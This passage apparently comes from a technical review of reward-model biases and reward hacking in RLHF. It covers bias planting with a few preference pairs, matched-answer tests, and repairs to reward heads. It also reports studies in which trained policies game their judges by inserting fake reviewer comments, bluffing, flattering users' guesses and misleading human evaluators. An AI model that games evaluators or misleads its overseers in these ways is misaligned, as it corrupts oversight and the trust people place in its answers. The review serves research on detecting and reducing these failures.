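| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

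Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. In every added pair, the reply with the feature lost, whatever the question. That suits vagueness, which people rarely want, but risks overcorrecting for lists, which people often want. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier test set for reward models, barely changed. A single model trained against length, jargon and vagueness together scored about 0.9% lower on RewardBench, and its preference for longer replies fell to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with any of the corrected reward models.

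Preference pairs that target some biases can leave others unchanged or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted existing Skywork pairs instead of adding new ones. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3% on hard test pairs, where style favours the worse reply, but fell from 87.6% to 74.0% on easy pairs, where style favours the better one. When the researchers based the weights on length alone, accuracy was 72.0% on hard pairs and 46.3% on easy ones. The original model evidently owed some of its accuracy on easy pairs to style, so a drop in accuracy after a correction may partly reflect the loss of that shortcut.

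### Planting a bias and training a chatbot on it

The strongest evidence that preference data causes these biases comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced one. They started with up to 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and deleted every pair containing the format under study. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen reply had the format and the rejected reply was the same text without it.

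| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest dose, at most about 100 added pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. The data must be the cause, because nothing else changed. But the conditions were ideal for planting a bias. The two replies in each added pair differed only in format, so the model could fit the label only by rewarding the format, and no remaining pair contradicted it. In ordinary data, the same number of biased pairs would compete with thousands of others. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists is not a practical cure, because it removed 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's score on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4 to 64.4.

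*BA-DPO* (2026) similarly isolated the effect of preference data, using the name signed at the end of a reply, which has little to do with quality. The starting policy used names from each group equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from the preference data. Policies trained with DPO picked up the annotators' bias in every setting and model tested.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how their planted bias affected a chatbot. Best-of-N sampling had a modest effect. With a reward model that favoured bold text and lists, the share of selected replies with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training the policy had a much larger effect. The researchers started with a Llama model that had no preference training and hardly ever used bold. They compared a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000. In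 each of the three rounds, the current policy wrote new replies and the reward model picked the best and worst. They also tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that scores the policy's replies during training.

| Policy | Replies with bold | Replies with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
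| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

One round of training multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and three rounds by about 100. Generating fresh replies contributed to this increase because each round gave the reward model new bold text to select. The researchers also reset the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy at the start of each round, so the penalty did little to keep the chatbot close to the original model. Answer quality did not collapse as the formatting spread. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5% after three rounds of DPO, although it fell to 73.6% with PPO. The rising AlpacaEval win rate is harder to interpret because its judge, GPT-4, is also biased toward bold text and lists.

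The use of bold can grow this much without the planted pairs. An earlier chatbot, trained from the same starting model by a similar method but with an ordinary reward model and more preference data, used bold in 41.5% of its replies.

Three rounds are a short run, and Zhang and colleagues did not test models larger than about eight billion parameters. Their figures do not show whether bold text would have levelled off near 27% or spread to almost every reply. The outcome depends on the size of the bonus relative to β, which cannot be worked out from the win rates.

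## Matched-answer tests of reward models

A matched-answer test measures the weight a finished reward model gives to style relative to correctness, which studies of preference data do not show. Researchers give the reward model two replies to the same prompt that differ in a known way, and record which one scores higher. They can hold the content fixed and vary the style, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed the bold formatting from 200 replies. They can also compare a correct, plain answer with a polished one that contains an error. A policy learns to trade accuracy for polish only if the polish raises the score more than the error lowers it.

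### A correct word against a line of padding

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had a reward model score three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which calls the cat an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, which is 0.18 above the correct one. By the reweighting formula, training at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of producing the padded wrong version rather than the correct one by about 37.

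The full test has about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. Outside the safety questions, GPT-4o wrote both replies to each prompt, so a reward model cannot do well by recognising the stronger chatbot. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors, and human annotators checked them. Every reply comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. In the hard pairs, which *Patterning in Practice* also used, the flawed reply has the more elaborate style. One of the strongest of nearly 40 reward models chose the correct reply in only 46.6% of these pairs.

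The answers in these pairs differ in detail as well as style. In the chat part, concise correct answers average 40 tokens, while formatted flawed ones average nearly 490. Someone might reasonably prefer a long answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence, so some of the failures may reflect a preference for detail.

Most matched-answer tests rely on a language model to rewrite replies, which can distort the result. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever change they ask for. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for a cheerful tone and subtracts 0.3 for typos. If GPT-4o rewrites a gloomy, badly typed reply to sound cheerful, the score rises by 0.4, and a test that uses a single rewrite, as many do, would attribute the whole rise to tone. The remedy in *RATE*, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also used, is to rewrite the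 cheerful version back into a gloomy one and compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so their scores differ only by the 0.1 for tone. This works if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if the reward for those changes simply adds to the reward for tone.

### Long answers and short ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Three are second-generation Skywork models, which share a training recipe but start from different language models. The largest Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The other two are a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and DeBERTa, an older model from the OpenAssistant project.

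To test for length bias, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A Llama chatbot attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same chatbot then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with both correct ones.

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats the wrong one | Long correct answer beats the wrong one |
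|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen Institute Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7% reflects a reward for length rather than skill at maths. The four newer models favour shorter answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study still favoured longer replies, so developers cannot assume whether a given model favours long or short answers.

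A reward model can reasonably mark down padding, since people often dislike it too. The penalty becomes a fault when a wrong answer beats a right one because the right one is longer. Part of the drop could also come from the rewriting, because an 8-billion-parameter chatbot rewrote only the long answers and may have made some of them clumsy or introduced mistakes.

### The price of admitting doubt

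To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers to questions from four datasets. A good reward model would rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last.

When the correct answer included the hedge and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the maths questions, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, it scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of cases.

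This penalty barely depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On questions where the Skywork Llama model had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, it still scored the unhedged wording higher in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. A policy trained on such a reward could raise its score by dropping the phrase everywhere, including where the hedge was justified. One clear exception was the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, where it scored wrong answers higher with the hedge than without it 62.6% of the time.

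### Answer order and familiar phrasing

Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option around in multiple-choice questions. An unbiased reward model would be equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa on maths questions, but only 0.8 for the Skywork Llama model on general academic questions. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy on maths differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models tended to favour the first over the last.

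The researchers then looked for rewards that depend on how much a reply resembles a particular chatbot's writing. They took 4,800 replies from 24 chatbots and measured how predictable each was to ten language models. For language model m, the measure was

log-probability per byte under m − median of the same figure for the other nine models

A high value means the reply reads more like m's own writing than like the other models'. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to replies that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's writing, with rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The strongest correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation in reward ranks. Across all ten language models, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1.

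This part of the study does not hold content fixed, so replies that resemble Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better. A stylistic preference is plausible, because Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models learn to recognise chatbots. But the reward models did not consistently favour replies that resembled the language model they were built on, and the smallest Skywork model gave such replies slightly lower scores.

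### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers, called activations. The repair looks for a direction in this space that corresponds to the bias:

1. Collect examples with the feature and without it, such as long and short correct solutions to the same problems.
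2. Record the final-layer activations for every example, and average each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction p.
4. For every new reply with activations h, remove the part of h that lies along p.

In symbols:

p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it), scaled to length one

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activations extend along p, and α sets how much of that to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of its activations with weights w, the score changes by −α × (p · h) × (w · p). Suppose w · p is 0.5, so that each unit along the length direction adds half a point. A padded reply with p · h = 4 gets 2 points from length, and a short one with p · h = 1 gets half a point. At α = 1 both replies lose these points, which removes the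 padded reply's 1.5-point advantage from length.

To correct several biases at once, the researchers first adjust the directions to be at right angles to each other, so that they don't remove the overlap twice.

The repair worked well on length and hedging. The four newer models' average loss when the correct maths answer was long fell from about 15 points to 4.5. DeBERTa's score on long answers dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is what we would expect from a model that was only guessing. The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero, though the reward models still tended to prefer plain answers where they had ranked the options correctly, and hedged ones where they had not. The repair reduced the effect of answer order less evenly. DeBERTa's spread on maths fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but the Skywork Llama model's stayed at about 7.6.

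The repair can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence on questions they could answer. For the larger Skywork Qwen model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork Llama model, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. Developers therefore have to find the right strength for each reward model.

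Removing the length, position and hedging biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers accepted any loss reliably below five points, a generous limit given that five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. For the larger Skywork Qwen model, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank from 10.7 to 5.5. With β unchanged, smaller gaps would weaken the incentive to produce good answers as well as the incentive to exploit style. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested the length repair with best-of-N sampling in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and the gain held on four of the five reward models.

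### Biases that resisted the repair

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's guess to the prompt, keeping only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the guess. The reward models preferred agreement with a wrong guess in 24% to 63% of cases, and with a right guess in 60% to more than 99%.

Removing the agreement direction reduced agreement with users who were right as well as those who were wrong. On one dataset, the larger Skywork Qwen model's agreement with wrong guesses fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but on questions it had got wrong on its own, its agreement with users who were right fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The Allen Institute model did worse on maths, where its agreement with wrong guesses rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and its agreement with right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The two kinds of agreement seem to share a direction, so a single projection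 can't remove one without the other.

Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant, but on weaker evidence. They argue that style is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture, and report no attempt to remove it from the reward scores. They trained simple classifiers to detect each bias from the activations, then removed one direction. The style classifiers' performance fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The length classifiers ended up at 0.51–0.77, so this test doesn't clearly distinguish style from the biases that responded to removal.

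### RewardHackBench: errors behind a professional finish

Fein and colleagues' wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by a chatbot. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set of replies that look sound but contain a deliberate fault. The set, RewardHackBench, was published in June 2026 and has 1,203 pairs, each with a good reply and a flawed one. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed replies average 1.01 times the length of the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an earlier general-purpose test.

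The researchers tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs. The last column shows how often the worst and best models in each category scored the good reply higher.

| Category | Fault in the flawed reply | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Surface mimicry | Invented or irrelevant citations, needless legal jargon | 55–90% |
| Broken reasoning | Leaves out part of a legal test, or reverses the burden of proof | 66–89% |
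| Sycophancy | Bends towards the user's preferred outcome, replaces the answer with disclaimers, or drops caveats | 63–86% |
| Off-topic | Answers a different question well | 47–92% |
| Style over substance | Fluent writing that hides factual, logical or task-related errors | 72–88% |

These averages combine very different results for different faults. When the flawed reply reversed the burden of proof, six of the eight models chose the good reply every time. When the flawed reply left out one element of a legal test, the models chose the good reply only 46% to 79% of the time. An omission contradicts nothing else in the reply, so a reward model can detect it only if the model has learned the full test.

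The results for caveats are milder than Fein and colleagues' results for hedging. Some flawed replies omitted words such as "likely" or "generally". The reward model GRM scored the good reply higher in only 21% of these pairs and FsfairX in 40%, but the other six models did so in 57% to 77%. Reward models may treat a specific legal qualification differently from a general admission of doubt.

The pairs are not always as closely matched as intended. In the paper's printed example, a tenant asks about defences against eviction and the procedural steps to take. The flawed reply adds an invented court case but also omits most of the procedural advice. A reward model could reject it for being incomplete without detecting the fake case.

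### How HARVE edits the reward

HARVE is the repair that Liu, Bo and colleagues propose alongside the test. It changes only the reward head, the final set of weights w that turns activations into a score. For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four legal subcategories with the lowest scores on a small training set. In each, they took only the pairs where the flawed reply had won, and averaged the difference in activations between the flawed and the good reply. On average this used about nine pairs per subcategory, and sometimes only three. The resulting directions may overlap, so a standard matrix method (singular value decomposition) converts them into a set at right angles. With P as the projection onto all of them, the edit is

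new w = w − α × P × w

For a single direction, this is algebraically the same as Fein and colleagues' repair, because removing a direction from the activations has the same effect on the score as removing it from the weights. The methods differ in which directions they remove and how strongly. At α = 1, the removed directions would not affect the score. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so every edited model penalises what it used to reward.

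The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good reply, before and after the edit.

| Reward model (parameters) | All pairs, before | Targeted subcategories | Other subcategories | Style over substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen (0.6 billion) | 67.5 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 75.7 → 75.7 |
| InternLM2 (1.8 billion) | 70.0 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 79.3 → 79.8 |
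| GRM Llama (3 billion) | 74.2 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 79.8 → 77.2 |
| Skywork V2 Llama (3 billion) | 82.8 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 83.9 → 83.4 |
| RM-Mistral (7 billion) | 71.0 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 71.5 → 73.6 |
| FsfairX (8 billion) | 71.8 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 75.7 → 76.7 |
| Skywork V1 Llama (8 billion) | 84.1 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 84.5 → 79.8 |
| InternLM2 (20 billion) | 79.9 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 88.1 → 83.4 |

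The targeted subcategories improved for every model. The researchers report an average gain of 21.1 points, although the scores in their results table give 24.0. They also write that the other subcategories improved for all eight models, but the table shows small falls for three. Style over substance got worse for four models, by up to 4.7 points.

This uneven pattern could arise if the edit penalises traces of rewriting as well as the fault. GPT-5-mini produced the flawed legal replies by rewriting the good ones once, so the averaged difference probably contains both. Penalising the traces would raise scores on other legal pairs made the same way but do little for the LLMBar pairs, which include all of the style-over-substance ones. To check whether the edit was only removing polish, the researchers estimated a general style direction by comparing long and short good replies. Removing that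 direction alone lowered scores on targeted pairs by 0.8 points, removing everything else in the fault directions raised them by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised them by 16.7. Simple length or polish is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check doesn't rule out traces of rewriting.

HARVE also raised scores on RM-Bench's hard pairs for seven of the eight models. RM-Mistral, which had the strongest edit, improved the most, from 44.4% to 65.1%. However, a reward model can also improve on these pairs just by penalising elaborate style. The researchers did not report scores on the easy pairs, where *Patterning in Practice* found that such a penalty lowered scores.

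They did not train a chatbot with an edited reward model either. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, did so three months later. Its method learns a separate edit for each of several named attributes, such as length, confidence and emoji use. For a new dataset, it applies the edits for the attributes that most affect the scores there. On a set of Arena votes where style conflicts with the voters' choice, the method raised five reward models' average agreement with voters from 32.8% to 50.8%.

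The researchers then trained two small chatbots with GRPO, using RM-Mistral as the reward. The Qwen chatbot's average reply grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. The edited model also led to a slightly higher quality score from an LLM judge, 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. The Llama chatbot's average reply grew from 301 to 318 words with the original model and shrank to 291 with the edited one, with almost identical quality scores. These runs cover one reward model, and the judge may have its own stylistic preferences, but they show that editing the reward head can change what a policy learns.

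### When polish outweighs a flaw

Before any edit, the same eight reward models chose the factually correct reply in only 17% to 55% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, compared with 66% to 89% for broken legal reasoning in RewardHackBench. In the legal pairs, both replies have the same length and professional tone, so an error often decides the result. In the chat pairs, the flawed reply is longer and often formatted, which usually outweighs the error. The subjects and the seriousness of the errors also differ, so presentation may not explain the whole gap.

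The flawed replies came from researchers' instructions, existing test sets or ordinary chatbot mistakes. None came from a policy trained against the reward model under test. Such a policy might never invent a court case or omit a legal element, especially if its starting model rarely makes such errors. It might also produce flaws that no researcher thought to include.

A good score on fixed pairs gives limited protection against a policy that tries many answers. Suppose a reward model scores the sound answer higher than a polished, flawed one 80% of the time. If a policy tries 16 different flawed answers and the reward model's mistakes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one outscores the sound answer. Mistakes on the same prompt are probably related, which would lower that figure, but training would reinforce any flawed answer that outscored the sound one.

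## Training experiments: what chatbots learn from a weak reward

During training, the policy learns to exploit weaknesses in the reward without being shown them. Its reward rises whether or not its answers improve, so researchers also track a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as accuracy against a hidden answer key or blind comparisons by people.

### Everyday conversation with a small judge

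In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The policy and the judge were both Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. For each conversation, the policy wrote 16 candidate lines. The judge compared each one with the line a person had written and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

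The average score from the judge rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the policy could reason before replying. Two annotators then compared the models' lines with the human ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, while neither judge-trained model won any comparisons. A model trained to imitate the human lines directly had a win rate of 47.25%, so the task was learnable.

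The average log probability that the policy assigned to the real human lines also fell, from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 with reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because reinforcement learning usually concentrates a policy on fewer replies, which can make any particular human line less likely.

In the paper's examples, the policy without reasoning produces a long monologue full of tangential worries, and the one with reasoning keeps reaffirming what the other speaker said. The policies also repeated recent turns word for word, asked needless questions and offered alternative lines in parentheses. Most of these habits probably helped with the second criterion, since a line that mentions more things is less likely to omit what the judge checks for. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a length term in the reward led to others.

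Before training, the researchers checked that their judge's scores on both criteria correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model whose own scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. This agreement on ordinary replies did little to prevent training from producing replies that exploited the judge. The same tricks worked less well on Claude, but the researchers did not train a policy with Claude as the judge, and such a policy might have found different tricks.

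### A policy that impersonates its judge

Mathematics problems allow a firmer outside check because each has a known answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw the solution but no answer key. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of yes votes.

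Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or another reviewer. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes described the problem as flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge's weights never changed.

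These habits carried over easily to new problems. When the policy trained on an answer key, its reward was much higher on training problems than on unseen ones, but the gap was smaller when the judge provided the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This fits the earlier prediction that a rewarded style can spread to prompts where training never favoured it.

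### Paying a critic to object

To fix this, the team added a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. The same model acts as both solver and critic, under different prompts. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. Suppose a wrong solution would win six of the eight votes unopposed, for a reward of 0.75. If the critic points out the error and four votes switch, the solver gets 0.25 and the critic gets 0.75. This lowers the reward for bluffing relative to the reward for correct solutions. However, the critic gets just as much reward for turning votes against a correct solution.

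With the critic, peak accuracy rose to 74.7%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop. Some of this stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The paper's statistics also overstate the certainty of the two-point gain, because they treat several attempts at the same question as independent.

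Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when prompted to be an "honest broker". Its critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, but they also included quibbles about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every prompt, which the researchers attribute to the judge's bias towards length. They therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. With the 150-word cap, the critic began using bold text and emphatic language, though the solver's accuracy did not fall.

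In another set of runs, the team weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The baseline's accuracy then collapsed sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. The critic invented quotations from the solution and the solver replied with accusations in capitals, so adding a critic to the reward can evidently improve the answers even when both sides argue badly.

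Simpler changes failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up reward hacking, and requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Critics that were not trained alongside the solver gave no improvement over the baseline. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate therefore doesn't reliably prevent the critic from misleading the judge.

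### How much a stronger judge helps

An alternative to a critic is a better judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two judges while holding everything else fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, and a judge checked each answer against a rubric. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76% to 82% of criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

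Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

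The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. Typically the judge gave credit to an answer that did only one of the two things a criterion asked for, or that merely touched on the right topic. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge to about the same degree.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) covered more judges, using school maths problems and much smaller policies. The table shows the results for a policy with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on.

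| Judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

The same policy ended at 32% when the reward came from an answer key, so the judges caused the collapses in the table. Within a model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but the two 7-billion-parameter judges gave very different results.

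Kenton and colleagues had written that reward hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang asked whether the gap between the two matters or only the judge's own ability. The 3-billion-parameter judge is about six times the size of the half-billion-parameter policy, while the 7-billion judge is only about five times the size of a 1.5-billion policy. Yet the larger judge's rate of accepting wrong answers took about 90 steps to rise halfway from its starting level to 100%, compared with 26 for the smaller judge. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap, although Wang's 12 pairings are too few to settle the question. None of them includes a policy far stronger than its judge, which is the case that worries people who expect to supervise more capable models.

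### Which weakness the policy finds

A judge can be accurate overall and still be easy to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied maths judges that sometimes mark an answer correct when it consists only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate on ordinary answers but accepted the brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. The original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

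The researchers predicted which trick a policy would adopt first by multiplying two numbers that they measured before training:

exposure = how often the policy already produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose a policy uses one trick in 3% of replies and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 replies per step, the trick is rewarded about 4.6 times per step. A trick that appears in only 1% of replies but is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The more common trick should therefore spread first, even though the judge rejects it more often. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first trick to spread always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

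The result is limited because Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy to produce the tricks. The tricks appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 of its natural replies, and runs without the fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. By contrast, chatbots already produce lists, bold text and reassurance often, so even a small bias in the judge gives these features high exposure from the start.

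Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of scores, so a reply that earns the only reward in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5. If six of the eight are rewarded, each of those six gets about 0.5. A trick that works is therefore reinforced far more strongly when honest attempts mostly fail.

### A habit that comes with better answers

All these exploits depend on the judge making mistakes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that a habit can also spread when the preference labels are right. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing "can you", about half its replies would be good and mention "AI", and the rest would be poor and not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four replies to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

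In 41.2% of pairs, the chosen reply mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 0.1%. But when two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its choices still scored the reply with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs, because the labels did not record why GPT-4.1 had chosen a reply.

The share of replies mentioning "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1's ratings of reply quality improved at the same time.

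Two processes contribute to the rise in replies containing "AI". First, the policy's good replies contain the word, so any reward for quality also favours the word. In best-of-N sampling, four outside reward models selected more replies containing "AI" even though they slightly penalised it. The increase disappeared when the researchers made replies with and without the word equally good. Second, the reward model learns to favour the word itself and can pass that preference on to the chatbot. Hahm and colleagues used such a reward model to train two ordinary chatbots in which "AI" had no link to quality. The share of replies containing the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so most of the large rise in the main experiment probably comes from the first process.

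The team also tried three reward models that other researchers had designed to resist reward hacking. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, RRM adds training pairs meant to separate relevant content from artifacts, and InfoRM compresses its representation of a reply to discard irrelevant features. The table gives the highest levels reached in PPO training. The win rate is against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

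| Reward model | Replies mentioning "AI" | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

RRM and InfoRM limited the habit mostly by limiting how much the policy improved. That is hard to avoid when a policy produces almost no good replies without the word, since a reward model can only score the replies it is given. Training examples of good replies without the word would address the cause more directly.

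Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between "AI" and quality, and say it is an open question whether such links arise in standard training. A weaker link could arise, for instance, if a model's more careful answers also tended to have headings. Even a slight quality advantage for replies with "AI" raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2% in best-of-16 sampling.

### Whether training teaches chatbots to mislead people

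Training can produce policies that fool people as well as judge models. In the best-known test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. After training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was barely more correct.

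| Task | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

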